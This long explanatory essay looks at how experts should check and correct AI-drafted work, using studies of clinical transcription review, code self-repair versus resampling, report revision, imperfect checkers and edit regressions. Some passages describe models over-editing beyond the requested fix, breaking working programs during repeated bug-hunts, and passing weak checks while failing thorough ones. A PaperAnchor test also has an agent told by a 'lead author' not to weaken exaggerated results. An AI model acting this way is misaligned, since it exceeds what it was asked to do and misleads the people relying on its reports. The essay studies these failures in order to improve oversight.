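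### When human review works

People have corrected some kinds of machine draft very well. O'Kane and colleagues write that human review of notes typed by speech-recognition software reduced the share with at least one clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018).

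Zhou and colleagues followed 217 notes that 144 physicians had dictated at two American health organisations in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript of each recording and counted the errors at every stage.

| Version of the note | All errors | Errors that left out words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
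|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition software | 8,161 | 2,829 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 174 | 41 | 14.7% |
| After the physician | 328 | 133 | 21 | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists reduced the number of clinically significant errors by 91%, and the physicians then roughly halved the number that remained. When a transcriptionist could not make out a word, they left a marked blank for the physician to fill in, but 16 of the notes that physicians signed still contained blanks. In three of those notes, the missing word was clinically significant.

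The table also shows that omissions are not always hard to find. Between the first version and the last, omissions fell by 95% and all other errors by 96%. The transcriptionists could check the text against a recording of everything the note was supposed to contain. The physicians had dictated the notes themselves, but typically signed them about a day after the transcript came back. They removed 24% of the remaining omissions and 32% of the other remaining errors.

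The economist has nothing like that recording. The official statistics can confirm a vacancy rate, but no document lists everything that an analysis of a nurse shortage ought to cover. A language model's errors also differ from speech software's in that they nearly always read naturally. Speech software transcribes words wrongly, and the result is often nonsense, such as "cereal" where a physician had said "serial". Some of its errors did read naturally, though, like an extra "no" that turned a blocked bile duct into a clear one.

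Large screening trials have also found that people do better with AI. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each scan, the standard method. In a colonoscopy trial, AI support raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. These results are consistent with the small study of missed cancers, because readers may overlook more of what the AI misses and still find more cancers in total, provided that the AI misses few.

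The results were less encouraging when physicians had to work out a diagnosis from a written case. In a trial with 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians gained little from the good advice available to them, which is the opposite problem from accepting all of its suggestions.

Sánchez suggests that the difference lies in how easily the user can check the output. A doctor can look at a spot that AI marks on a scan, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes about as much reasoning as reaching one independently. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits the other studies here. The transcriptionists could replay the recording, whereas a physician who received the draft about a stomach bug had to work out the child's illness from the symptoms. The economist can look up the vacancy rate in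 a minute, but would have to do much of the analysis themselves to check whether pay is the main reason nurses leave.

Everyday practice also differs from Biro's simulation. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals at a large New York health system used only 19.4% of the AI drafts they received. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise reports that clinicians in live pilots used few drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Busy clinicians evidently don't send drafts automatically. But they may ignore a draft because it is too long or because the message needs no answer, and these studies did not count the errors left in the replies patients received. Clinicians in practice can also discard a draft and write their own reply, while Biro's physicians had to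 edit the drafts they were given.

### Does finding one error make an expert more careful?

None of these studies tests the economist's situation, in which an expert has already found errors in a draft and then reads on. Finding three wrong claims out of ten should make anyone suspicious of the rest, but a reader may also relax after finding something. Radiologists call this "satisfaction of search" when a reader spots one abnormality on a scan, stops looking, and misses a second.

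Biro's results suggest that catching one error does not make a physician reliable at catching others. The 20 physicians had four chances each to catch an error, and they caught about 27 of the 80 errors. One physician caught all four. The other 19 caught about 23 between them, and none caught more than three, so at least seven of them must have corrected one faulty draft and sent another. Catching an error may still have made them more careful than they would otherwise have been, but these totals can't show whether it did. Each error was also in a message to a different patient, so finding one was weaker evidence about the next than it would be within a single report.

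Do and colleagues' participants worked within a single draft. Those with a rough draft deleted an average of 11 passages per video, mostly for repetition, so they plainly knew the draft was poor. Yet this group nearly always left out the baking powder. An editor can know that a draft is bad without knowing all of its faults, and these editors seem to have spent their effort on the repetition they could see.

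Other experiments have warned people in general terms. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, describes one in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable. In another, which Sánchez describes, 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some then received language-model suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than colleagues whose suggestions had no planted errors. The training did not eliminate the effect, but the trial can't show whether it reduced it, because every participant had taken the course.

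The economist looked up the answers and found three specific errors in this draft, which is stronger than a general warning. Looking up an answer may itself protect people from the AI's errors. The experts in *EduPanel* could compare the AI's ratings with their own, and they agreed clearly less with the planted errors than with the correct ratings. They changed their own rating in only 21% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and not all of those changes were in the wrong direction. A later section covers methods that have the expert reach a judgment before seeing the AI's.

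A fairly simple, direct test would be to give two groups of experts the same report with the same ten hidden errors, and add a glaring error to the first page for one group only. If that group found more of the hidden errors, an expert who has just noticed a mistake by the model would be a good choice to keep checking the draft. If it found fewer, the economist should correct the three claims and pass the other 30 to a colleague.

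## Does a model do better by revising its draft or by starting afresh?

Instead of correcting the draft by hand, the economist can return it to the model with notes on the three errors, which researchers call self-repair, or give the model the original task again without the draft, which they call resampling. Most experiments comparing the two use computer programs instead of reports, because programs come with tests. A test runs the program on an input and compares the output with the right answer, so researchers can mark thousands of attempts without an expert reading any. No such test exists for an analysis of a nurse shortage, which limits how far the results apply to it.

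### Giving both methods the same budget

A second attempt often succeeds just because it is another attempt. If a model solves a programming problem half the time, at least one of two independent attempts will succeed 75% of the time. Suppose a researcher instead shows the model its failed program and asks for a correction, and the overall success rate is also 75%. Repair is then 25 points better than a single attempt, but no better than a second attempt made with no information about the error. A fair comparison therefore allows both methods the same number of attempts or the same amount of generated text.

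Olausson, Inala and colleagues compared repairing code with starting afresh in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023), using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama, an open model from Meta. Each model wrote programs for Python puzzles, explained why the failed ones had failed, and wrote corrected versions. Each model also wrote an equal number of programs from scratch. Repair often did no better than starting afresh, especially when the models could write only a few programs.

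Whether repair did better than starting afresh depended on the split between first drafts and repairs. With ten first drafts, each repaired once, GPT-4 solved 5% more puzzles than with 20 fresh attempts. With two first drafts, each repaired ten times, it solved 3% fewer than with 22 fresh attempts. Ten drafts are more likely than two to include one that is nearly right.

Repair worked much better when the model had better explanations of the errors. When a stronger model wrote the explanations for a weaker one, repair beat fresh attempts at every budget. Olausson and colleagues also asked 16 programmers to explain what was wrong with 40 programs that GPT-4 had written. The share of GPT-4's corrections that passed the tests rose from 33.3% with its own explanations to 52.6% with the programmers', and from 3.7% to 14.7% on the hardest puzzles. GPT-4's explanations were plainly inaccurate in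 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers.

The economist's notes serve the same purpose as the programmers' explanations. If a note gives the official vacancy rate and its source, the model only has to make a small edit, whereas after "check your figures" it must first find the error. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones probably diagnose their own errors better, but no model can work out what the ministry's exit surveys found unless someone supplies them.

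### An experiment with a placebo

A study from July 2026 examined why repair can fail. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, used three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open model for programming, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model attempted 378 short Python tasks. After a failure it had up to eight retries, under one of four conditions:

1. **Resampling:** the model received only the original task.
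2. **Placebo:** it also received its failed program and a notice that the program was wrong.
3. **Feedback:** it received the failed program and the test result, with the input, the expected output and the actual output.
4. **Reflection:** it received the same material as under feedback, with an instruction to explain the failure in words before rewriting.

The placebo is a control, as in a drug trial. If it does worse than resampling, having the old attempt in the prompt hurts performance. If feedback does better than the placebo, the test result helps.

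| Model size | First attempt | Resampling | Placebo | Feedback | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.566 | 0.749 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.688 |
| 3 billion | 0.598 | 0.778 | 0.709 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| 7 billion | 0.709 | 0.820 | 0.802 | 0.810 | 0.828 |

As the table shows, resampling solved 74.9% of tasks at 1.5 billion parameters, while every form of repair solved 68.8%. At 7 billion, chance could explain the differences between the four conditions. The test results made no measurable difference compared with the placebo at any model size. Feedback raised the smallest model's score 12 points above its first attempt, so a comparison with the first attempt alone would have hidden these findings.

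Verma attributes this to anchoring, which also affects human editors. When the prompt contained the failed program, 33–68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% under resampling. Adding solved examples from other tasks made no difference, so the longer prompt was not the cause. Asking the model for an explanation, a condition called reflection, cut near-identical retries by about a third but used 2.5 to 5.5 times as much text as resampling.

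*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents built on small models, which call software tools and read the results. Once a failed call and its error message were in the transcript, all six models tested became more likely to write that same call. In 19% of cases, the model's most likely next output was an exact copy of the failed call, compared with none beforehand. The failed call accounted for nearly all of the effect, and the error message had little influence in either direction.

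In Verma's experiment, the penalty for seeing the old attempt shrank as first attempts got better. A small DeepSeek model that solved 20% of tasks at first did 13.8 points worse with the placebo than with resampling. The largest Qwen model, which solved 71% at first, did 1.9 points worse. Across six set-ups from two model families, the correlation between first-attempt success and the size of the penalty was 0.96. Six set-ups are too few to establish a general rule, but it is plausible that staying close to an earlier attempt does less harm if that attempt was nearly right.

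### Why another study favours repair

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about repair three months earlier. The study gave seven models from Meta, Alibaba and Google up to four chances to repair each failed program. Every model improved, by 5 to 17 percentage points on one set of problems and by 16 to 30 on another. Those gains are relative to a single attempt, so they don't show that repair beats resampling.

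For four of the models, Arimbur also drew five fresh attempts per problem. This resampling scored higher than repair for the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B (79.9% to 76.8%). Repair scored higher for Llama 4 Scout (89.6% to 86.0%) and Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% to 90.9%). Qwen3 32B scored 92.7% either way. The largest of these gaps is only about six of the 164 problems.

The two studies mostly tested models of different strength, so they disagree less than they seem to. Arimbur's weakest model has 8 billion parameters and solved 67% of problems on the first attempt, which makes it similar to Verma's largest. For both models, resampling did as well as repair or slightly better. The three models for which repair matched or beat resampling all solved at least 75% on the first attempt. These percentages are only roughly comparable because the problem sets differ.

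The studies also set the models' randomness differently. Verma used the same setting for all retries. Arimbur turned randomness off for repair but left it fairly high for resampling, since fresh attempts without randomness would nearly all be the same. Some of repair's advantage may therefore come from the lower randomness rather than the error messages, as Arimbur acknowledges.

How often repair succeeds also depends on the type of error. In Arimbur's study, models repaired about 77% of errors in which a program used an undefined name and about 66% of syntax errors, but only about 45% of errors in which the program ran but gave a wrong answer. An error message about an undefined name identifies what is missing, while a wrong answer shows only that something in the reasoning failed. Arimbur suggests repairing easily diagnosed errors and starting afresh after errors of logic, but did not test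 this. In the nurse analysis, a wrong vacancy rate is easy to diagnose and fix, while a mistaken conclusion about why nurses leave is closer to an error of logic.

Arimbur found that repair used 11–54% fewer tokens than resampling, whereas Verma found that resampling used the fewest resources at every size. The difference may be largely due to how usage was counted. Arimbur's models stopped repairing a program as soon as it passed, but the resampling figures appear to include all five attempts at every problem, even those that the first attempt solved.

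Strong models can still stick too closely to their own earlier work when the task is hard enough. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested models including Google's Gemini 2.5, since superseded, on competition mathematics and programming. Independent attempts did better than a chain of revisions. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt did not lower accuracy, so prompt length did not explain the difference. But models reasoned much more briefly once they had an earlier solution to work from, and their solutions became more alike. On one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro's fifth, seventh and eighth programs were identical, although each time it had received a message that the program failed a test.

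Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smaller version, solved about 62% of those programming problems at the first attempt, which is close to the rate at which Verma's small models solved much easier tasks. The quality of the draft may therefore matter more than the general strength of the model, and an economist with a poor draft from an excellent model might still get a better result by starting again.

### Newer models and longer tasks

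Britain's AI Security Institute ran a broader comparison in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026). The researchers tested six models, the newest being Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and let them submit answers repeatedly within a large token budget. They compared using a fixed budget for one long run with dividing it among several independent runs.

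Dividing the budget helped most on two tests that the models answered without tools: HealthBench, which marks answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields. It helped least on programming and mathematics tasks in which the models worked with tools and files that persisted from one step to the next.

A fresh start on such a task discards what the model has already learned. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) examined coding agents with a limit of 75,000 tokens. In its example, an agent that restarts has 55,000 tokens left and must explore the code again. In 216 of 224 settings, letting the original run continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost than either of two restart policies. However, one policy restarted runs that were predicted early on to fail and the other restarted runs at random, whereas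 the economist already knows that the draft has errors.

The nurse analysis resembles both kinds of task. The finished text is a long written answer, like those in HealthBench, but a research agent may have put most of its effort into finding and reading sources. A fresh start loses that work, except for the sources the economist passes on.

### Revising written analyses

Tests on essays and legal answers show that models revise well when told what is wrong but poorly otherwise. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave 34 models 1,000 problems, including questions from California's bar exam and essay questions from Korean universities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten things a good answer should contain, and an answer passed only if it contained them all.

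Without guidance, the models barely improved over five rounds of revision. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 29.5% to 31.3% and GPT-5 from 27.5% to 29.1%. When the researchers told the models which checklist items they had failed, Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4%. Part of that gain was built in, because the researchers used the same checklist to write the notes and grade the answers. When the models received notes on only half of the items, they fixed those problems but still struggled with the rest. If the economist's notes cover three errors, the model will probably correct those three and leave most of the others.

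Models don't always correct their errors, even with very good feedback. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), models received feedback from another model that had access to nearly complete correct answers, but their accuracy still levelled off below what the feedback should have made possible.

A newer study, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), tested how well Gemini 3 Flash improved answers with and without ordinary user feedback. Some were good answers with planted errors, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing crucial detail. The model fixed 86% of these errors without feedback and 96% with it. For faults that users had pointed out in real conversations, feedback raised the rate from 70% to 89%. Another model judged whether each fault was fixed, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators on the real conversations,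 so the result for planted errors is more reliable.

Long research reports are harder to revise. Chen and colleagues told their five research agents, "Please reflect on your current report and revise it." Only one agent's report then covered noticeably more of the required material. Another agent, Perplexity's, returned a report without citations 68% of the time. When a single message contained more specific notes, reports gained more coverage and the agents did less damage to other content. It therefore makes sense for the economist to finish checking before sending any notes.

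None of these writing studies compared revision using an expert's notes with a fresh attempt on the same budget, so there is no direct experimental evidence on which works better for written analyses. HealthBench comes closest, but its answers are much shorter than a report and the models received at most a score as feedback.

The coding results may also overstate the benefit of resampling for longer work. A short program either passes its tests or fails, so one passing attempt is enough. A report with 40 claims is free of errors only if all 40 are right. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, only 13% of drafts will have no errors (0.95 multiplied by itself 40 times). Replacing a whole draft because two claims are wrong then brings no improvement on average, because the new draft will also average two wrong claims. An expert who can fix the two claims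 individually keeps the 38 that were right.

That argument assumes the errors are unrelated, so it does not apply to a draft that misread the question.

### Combining repair and fresh attempts

Several recent systems for programming combine revising with starting afresh. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) describes one that makes 24 attempts at a problem and starts again from the original task on every fifth attempt, beginning with the first. On the other attempts, the model works from its last attempt and the feedback on it. The model can thus use feedback, but a bad approach influences only a few attempts before the next restart.

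Other systems decide what to try next after each failure. *CodeRescue* (2026) uses the problem and the error message to choose between patching the program, writing a new one to a different plan, and calling a stronger model. The system in *Make Every Expansion Count* (Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) keeps a collection of failed programs, each with several proposed edits. A small model estimates how many more steps each edit would need to reach a working program, based on the test output, a diagnosis of the failure and the text of the edit. The system then makes the most promising edit, whichever program it belongs to.

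On problems it had not seen in training, this method took 11.5 revisions on average to find a solution, compared with 14.6 for the best existing method and 16.5 for choosing at random. When Sharony and colleagues withheld the descriptions of the failures and the edits from the small model, the number of revisions rose by 45%. With eleven other models writing the code, the advantage was much smaller, about one percentage point in success rate. Still, the descriptions clearly contained information that the share of failed tests did not. The economist likewise learns more from what the three errors were than from how many there were.

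*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends starting again once further corrections no longer change the model's basic interpretation of the task. By that point, the requirements are scattered across the first request, later corrections and rejected proposals, and the partly finished work is still based on the first interpretation. The new run should begin from a single, current statement of what the user wants. If the economist has told the model twice that the ministry wants to know why nurses leave, and the draft keeps returning to recruitment, a third note is unlikely to help, but a new conversation with a rewritten request might.

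Rewriting the request also changes the comparison. Verma and Arimbur resampled with the original task word for word to isolate the effect of the old attempt. An expert who has just spent an hour finding errors can write a much better request than the first one, so these experiments probably understate how well regeneration can work when an expert rewrites the request.

### Errors that come back

If the economist changes nothing, the new draft may repeat the old errors. A mistake that arises by chance in 30% of runs has about a 0.2% chance of appearing in all of five independent runs. But if the model takes its headcounts from the ministry's table, and that table counts midwives as nurses, every draft will contain the mistake.

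Some errors recur because of the model itself. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models trivia and science questions. When an answer was wrong, they asked the same question 15 more times and called the error self-consistent if all 15 new answers meant the same as the first. As models grew from a few billion parameters to about 70 billion, other errors became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. All of these models are now old and small, so the rates may differ for current models.

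Agreement between two drafts from the same model is therefore weak evidence that the shared claim is true. A draft from a different model is a more useful check. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B had made a self-consistent error. But changing the model won't fix a faulty table or an ambiguous request, because the new model will work from the same material.

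If a fresh draft repeats an error from the first one, the error is probably not due to chance, and the economist's next step is to check the sources and the wording of the request instead of generating a third draft.

### When the checker also makes mistakes

With perfect tests, more attempts can only help, because a wrong program never passes. Written work has no perfect test. Someone might still generate drafts until one satisfies a reviewer or a second model, but a checker that sometimes passes bad drafts limits how good the chosen draft can be.

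Suppose 60% of drafts are right, and the checker passes 95% of right drafts and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 drafts, 57 are right and pass (95% of 60), and 8 are wrong and pass (20% of 40). Of the 65 that pass, 57 are right, or about 88%. If the checker rejects a draft, the next one has the same chances of being right and of passing, so about 88% of accepted drafts are right, however many drafts the economist tries.

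| Drafts allowed | Chance that the checker accepts one | Chance of ending with a right draft | Chance of ending with a wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 57% | 8% |
| 2 | 88% | 77% | 11% |
| 3 | 96% | 84% | 12% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 88% | 12% |

More drafts make the economist more likely to end up with something to send to the minister, but also make it more likely that what they send is wrong.

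The result is worse if some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the model gets half its tasks right 90% of the time and the other half only 30% of the time, which still averages 60%. With the same checker and unlimited attempts, 98% of accepted drafts are right on easy tasks but only 67% on hard tasks, an average of 82%. The drafts accepted in the first round are mostly for easy tasks, so later rounds consist largely of hard tasks, where accepted drafts are more often wrong.

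Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this effect in programming. They accepted programs that passed a standard set of tests, then ran a much more thorough set to see which ones worked. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the first set and failed the second. Some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When the researchers assigned a penalty to wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if the attempts were free, and it could be zero for a weak model when the penalty was large.

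A better checker or a higher share of correct drafts would raise the limit, but generating more drafts would not. If the checker in the example passed only 5% of wrong drafts, 97% of accepted drafts would be right. If a better request and better sources made 80% of drafts right, the original checker would be enough to reach 95%.

A second model may be a weaker checker than the example assumes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at pairs of revisions by Gemini 3 Flash in which only one had fixed the fault. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, when asked which was better, chose the fixed version in 55% of the pairs with planted errors and 34% of those from real conversations. In a related test, Gemini 3 Flash judged less accurately on questions where it had needed feedback to fix the fault itself (72%, compared with 88% on the others). A model may therefore tend to let through errors that it would make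 itself.

Human reviewers also miss errors, and the physicians in Biro's experiment missed two thirds of those in AI-drafted messages. If the economist accepted two thirds of wrong drafts, 68% of the drafts they accepted would be right, hardly better than the 60% they would get by accepting the first draft unread.

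## What has to be checked again after a change?

Suppose the economist corrects the three wrong claims and keeps the rest of the draft. One of the three gives the northern region's vacancy rate as 8.4%, when the official figure is 4.8%. Fixing the number takes a few seconds, but the model also used the wrong figure elsewhere in the analysis, and those passages no longer match the table.

### Following one corrected figure

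This is the table in the draft, with invented numbers, before and after the correction:

| Region | Nursing posts | Vacancy rate in the draft | Vacant posts in the draft | Corrected rate | Corrected vacant posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 12,500 | 8.4% | 1,050 | 4.8% | 600 |
| East | 10,000 | 7.0% | 700 | 7.0% | 700 |
| South | 15,000 | 6.0% | 900 | 6.0% | 900 |
| West | 12,500 | 4.0% | 500 | 4.0% | 500 |
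| Whole country | 50,000 | 6.3% | 3,150 | 5.4% | 2,700 |

According to the text below the table, a third of all vacant posts are in the North (1,050 of 3,150). The correct share is 22% (600 of 2,700). The draft also ranks the North's shortage as the worst, but on the corrected figures it is third, behind the East and the South. Because of that ranking, the draft recommends that the ministry start paying nurses to stay in the North. The same reasoning now supports paying nurses to stay in the East instead.

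Even a sentence that doesn't mention the North can become wrong. The East's share of all vacant posts rises from 22% to 26%, although the East's own figures haven't changed. The claim that the West has the lowest vacancy rate is still correct, but the economist has to check the table again to know that.

The correction can also invalidate an earlier check. If the economist confirmed the "third of all vacant posts" figure by dividing two numbers in the draft's own table, that check no longer supports the figure.

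### Tracing what depends on a claim

To find the affected passages, the economist can number the draft's claims and write beside each one which others it relies on. The national rate, the shares and the ranking rely on the table, and the recommendation relies on the ranking. After a correction, the economist rechecks whatever relies directly on the corrected claim, then whatever relies on the claims that changed as a result, and so on.

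The search can stop at any claim the change doesn't affect. If the correct rate had been 8.3% instead of 8.4%, the national rate would still round to 6.3% and the North would still come first, so the economist could leave the recommendation alone.

Searching the document for "8.4" is quicker but misses passages that depend on the number without repeating it, such as "one post in twelve" and "the acute shortage in the North". Kruthof (2026), in *EditPropBench*, tested whether models find such passages. Each model received an artificial research paper and one fact to change, such as reducing a dataset from 215 documents to 80. Software had generated the papers from lists of facts and recorded which sentences depended on which fact, so Kruthof knew every sentence that had to change.

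Each test had about 16 such sentences. Roughly two thirds repeated the number, and models updated nearly all of those. Just under a quarter described it more loosely, for example by calling the dataset "neither tiny nor sprawling". The best of five systems correctly updated 70.5% of these harder sentences, and the worst updated 14.8%. When the best model had to write a plan before editing, its score fell to 55.5%.

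The papers were artificial and another model did much of the marking, so the exact rates may not apply to a policy analysis. But the underlying problem is common. Kruthof had a model search 199 real papers on language-technology datasets and tests, and it found that 74 contained descriptions that depended on a number.

### What a comparison of versions shows

Word processors can compare two versions of a document and mark every difference, which is a good way to find unwanted changes. The comparison marks any change to the economist's seven confirmed claims. Comparing Deloitte's July and September reports, for example, shows the new footnote that replaced an apparently correct one.

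Comparing versions does not reveal a sentence that should have changed but didn't. After the economist corrects the table, the recommendation to start in the North is unmarked, just like the sentences that are still right, so the economist also needs the list of dependencies.

Comparing versions also helps little when nearly everything has changed, and models often change more than they need to. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions and asked models to fix them. In one case the correct repair was a single line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Both repairs passed the same tests.

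A short instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced unnecessary changes from roughly 20% of the function to 13%, averaged over 50 combinations of model and settings. The share of fixes that worked also rose by 2.3 percentage points. The economist could add a similar sentence to the notes, but the remaining 13% shows that it may not prevent every unnecessary change.

How people receive a model's suggestions also affects how much of the text they change. In *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025), 22 students revised essays in Microsoft Word with an AI assistant. One version of the assistant attached short comments to exact passages, and the other replied in a chat window. When fixing grammar, word choice and style, students changed 6.8% of the document with the comments and 22.5% with the chat. One student said of the chat version, "I kind of just copy-pasted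 the whole revised essay."

Lou and colleagues conclude that the revisions were of comparable quality, but they report no quality scores, so the experiment is better evidence about the size of edits than about their quality. Students also found the comments more mentally demanding, rating them 81 out of 100, compared with 52 for the chat. When students had to reorganise an essay's argument, the amount they changed did not clearly differ between the two methods. Comments attached to passages would therefore suit the economist's three wrong claims better than a draft about the wrong question.

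### How often do fixes cause new faults?

Nobody seems to have measured how often correcting a policy analysis makes another part of it wrong. Software engineers have measured how often fixing a program breaks another part of it, which they call a regression. They could do this because large projects record which change caused each fault.

*An Exploratory Study on Regression Vulnerabilities* (2022) cites a study of four large operating systems by Yin and colleagues, which found that at least 14.8–24.4% of fixes for faults discovered after release were incorrect. Developers who had never worked on the affected files wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes. *Repairing Deep Neural Networks* (2020) examined 100 fixes for neural-network code on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and found that 29% introduced a new fault. *RippleGUItester* (2026) reports that 12.2% of all code changes to the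 Firefox browser, including new features, introduced a fault despite testing and review before release.

Larger fixes need further fixes more often. *Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026) counted how often developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had to fix an earlier fix. (AI models did the analysis and wrote nearly all of the paper under Beale's direction.) Within two years, about 2 further fixes followed for every 100 fixes that changed one or two lines, compared with about 35 for every 100 that changed 81–160 lines. Fixes needed 1.1 to 1.5 times as many follow-ups as ordinary changes of the same size. Not all of these follow-ups are regressions, because a follow-up may complete an earlier repair instead of undoing damage.

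The counts also depend on how hard people look for errors. In 2026, as AI tools came into wide use, follow-ups to fixes between one and three years old became about three times as frequent, although the faults had been there all along. Likewise, an analysis that nobody has complained about since its last correction may contain errors that nobody has looked for.

A correction is especially risky when the original was right. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) examined 406 cases in which a model wrongly rejected a correct program and proposed a fix. In 17.5% of them, the program with the proposed fix failed its tests or did not run. Similarly, if the economist marks a sound claim as an error, perhaps because two official series define nurses differently, the correction may introduce an error.

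Software teams guard against regressions by rerunning all their tests after each change, which takes very little time. The economist has to look up every affected claim again, which takes much longer, so the list of dependencies matters more for a document than for a program.

### Many rounds of editing

Regressions can accumulate when a model edits the same document repeatedly. In the 20-edit experiment described earlier, Laban and colleagues measured the damage by pairing each edit with its reverse. For example, a model split a charity's accounts into one file per type of expense and then merged the files, which should have restored the original accounts.

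About 80% of the damage occurred in rounds where a document lost at least 10 points out of 100, while other rounds left the document almost intact. GPT 5.4 had at least one such drop in 55% of its 20-edit chains. Longer documents lost more points. After 20 edits, the same model scored 91 for documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60 for documents of about 10,000. The strongest models also tended to alter content instead of deleting it, and an altered figure is harder to notice than a missing paragraph.

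Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the experiment as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and says commercial systems can limit the damage by checking as they go. The sudden jumps support this. If the economist compares versions after every round and keeps the last good one, they should be able to see a serious failure when it happens and reverse it easily.

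Repeatedly asking a model to find more errors is also risky. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) had two small models repeatedly look for bugs in the same programs, with no test results and no record of earlier versions. In one set-up that started from correct programs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke 29% of the working programs in each round and repaired 6% of the broken ones. In some runs, the model ended up adding and removing the same changes indefinitely. Stronger models would probably do better, but they would also have no new evidence about which claims were wrong.

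### Checking each number as the model writes it

*PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, November 2026) tested when a check should take place. It had AI agents revise research papers and required them to write a "recipe" for each number they added or changed, meaning a few lines of code that calculate the number from the raw data. For the claim that a third of vacant posts are in the North, the recipe would divide the North's vacant posts by the national total. Software then runs the recipe and, without using a model, checks whether the result rounds to the number in the text.

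The main experiment used 24 drafts, made from eight research projects with three sets of planted errors each. Most drafts had six errors and a few had four, for a total of 138. Up to four errors per draft exaggerated the results of the paper's own method by 6–13%, and the others were wrong last digits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 revised each draft in response to an AI-written review, which also asked for new analyses. The researchers repeated this under seven conditions:

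| Condition | Planted errors left per paper | Correct numbers turned wrong, all papers | New numbers per paper | Agent's steps per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 0 | 30.6 | 7.1 |
| Agent may run the check if it chooses | 2.96 | 0 | 9.8 | 6.6 |
| Software refuses some edits at random, without checking | 2.71 | 0 | 12.1 | 16.5 |
| A stronger model audits the finished paper | 0.12 | 14 | 38.9 | 14.0 |
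| Automatic feedback after each edit | 0 | 0 | 13.4 | 8.7 |
| Software blocks any edit with a failing number | 0 | 0 | 12.6 | 19.9 |
| Software fills in each number from its recipe | 0 | 0 | 12.8 | 7.8 |

Without a check, the agent corrected 61 of the 138 errors while responding to the review. Giving it a checking tool hardly helped. Random refusals served as a placebo, to test whether agents would find the errors just because an obstacle made them look again. The agents mostly did not find them. With any of the three automatic checks, no planted errors remained. Blocking bad edits worked no better than giving feedback and took more than twice as many steps.

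The audit of the finished paper worked nearly as well, but it changed 14 correct numbers to wrong ones. Thirteen of these came from a single dispute in one paper over which models to count, so the total is weak evidence of how often audits introduce errors. The dispute does show how one mistaken correction can spread through a document.

Each new number is another claim that nobody has checked. Without a check, the agent added about 31 numbers per paper, compared with 10 to 13 when it had to write recipes. In a separate sample of 300 numbers that agents had added or changed while revising papers, about 4% were wrong. At that rate, 31 new numbers would contain about one error. The economist who asks for three corrections and "a bit more detail on the regions" should therefore expect extra checking.

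The agents accepted the recalculated values even when they had a reason not to. In another test, the agent received a note from the "lead author" with instructions not to weaken the paper's main results, but with automatic feedback it still corrected all 96 exaggerated results.

This experiment was a best case for the method, because every planted error was in a number that already had a working recipe. A recipe can also calculate the wrong thing. When people recalculated part of the 300-number sample by hand, they found 16 errors. The recipes had caught 14 of them. One of the two errors the recipes missed was a count of 14 data series when only 12 were distinct. The check covers only numbers, so it would catch an outdated "33%" but not "the North has the worst shortage" or the recommendation that follows from it.

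The economist can get some of the same benefit from a spreadsheet. If formulas calculate the national rate, the shares and the ranking from the four regional rates, correcting the 8.4% figure updates them all. The economist still has to copy the new values into the text and reconsider the recommendation.

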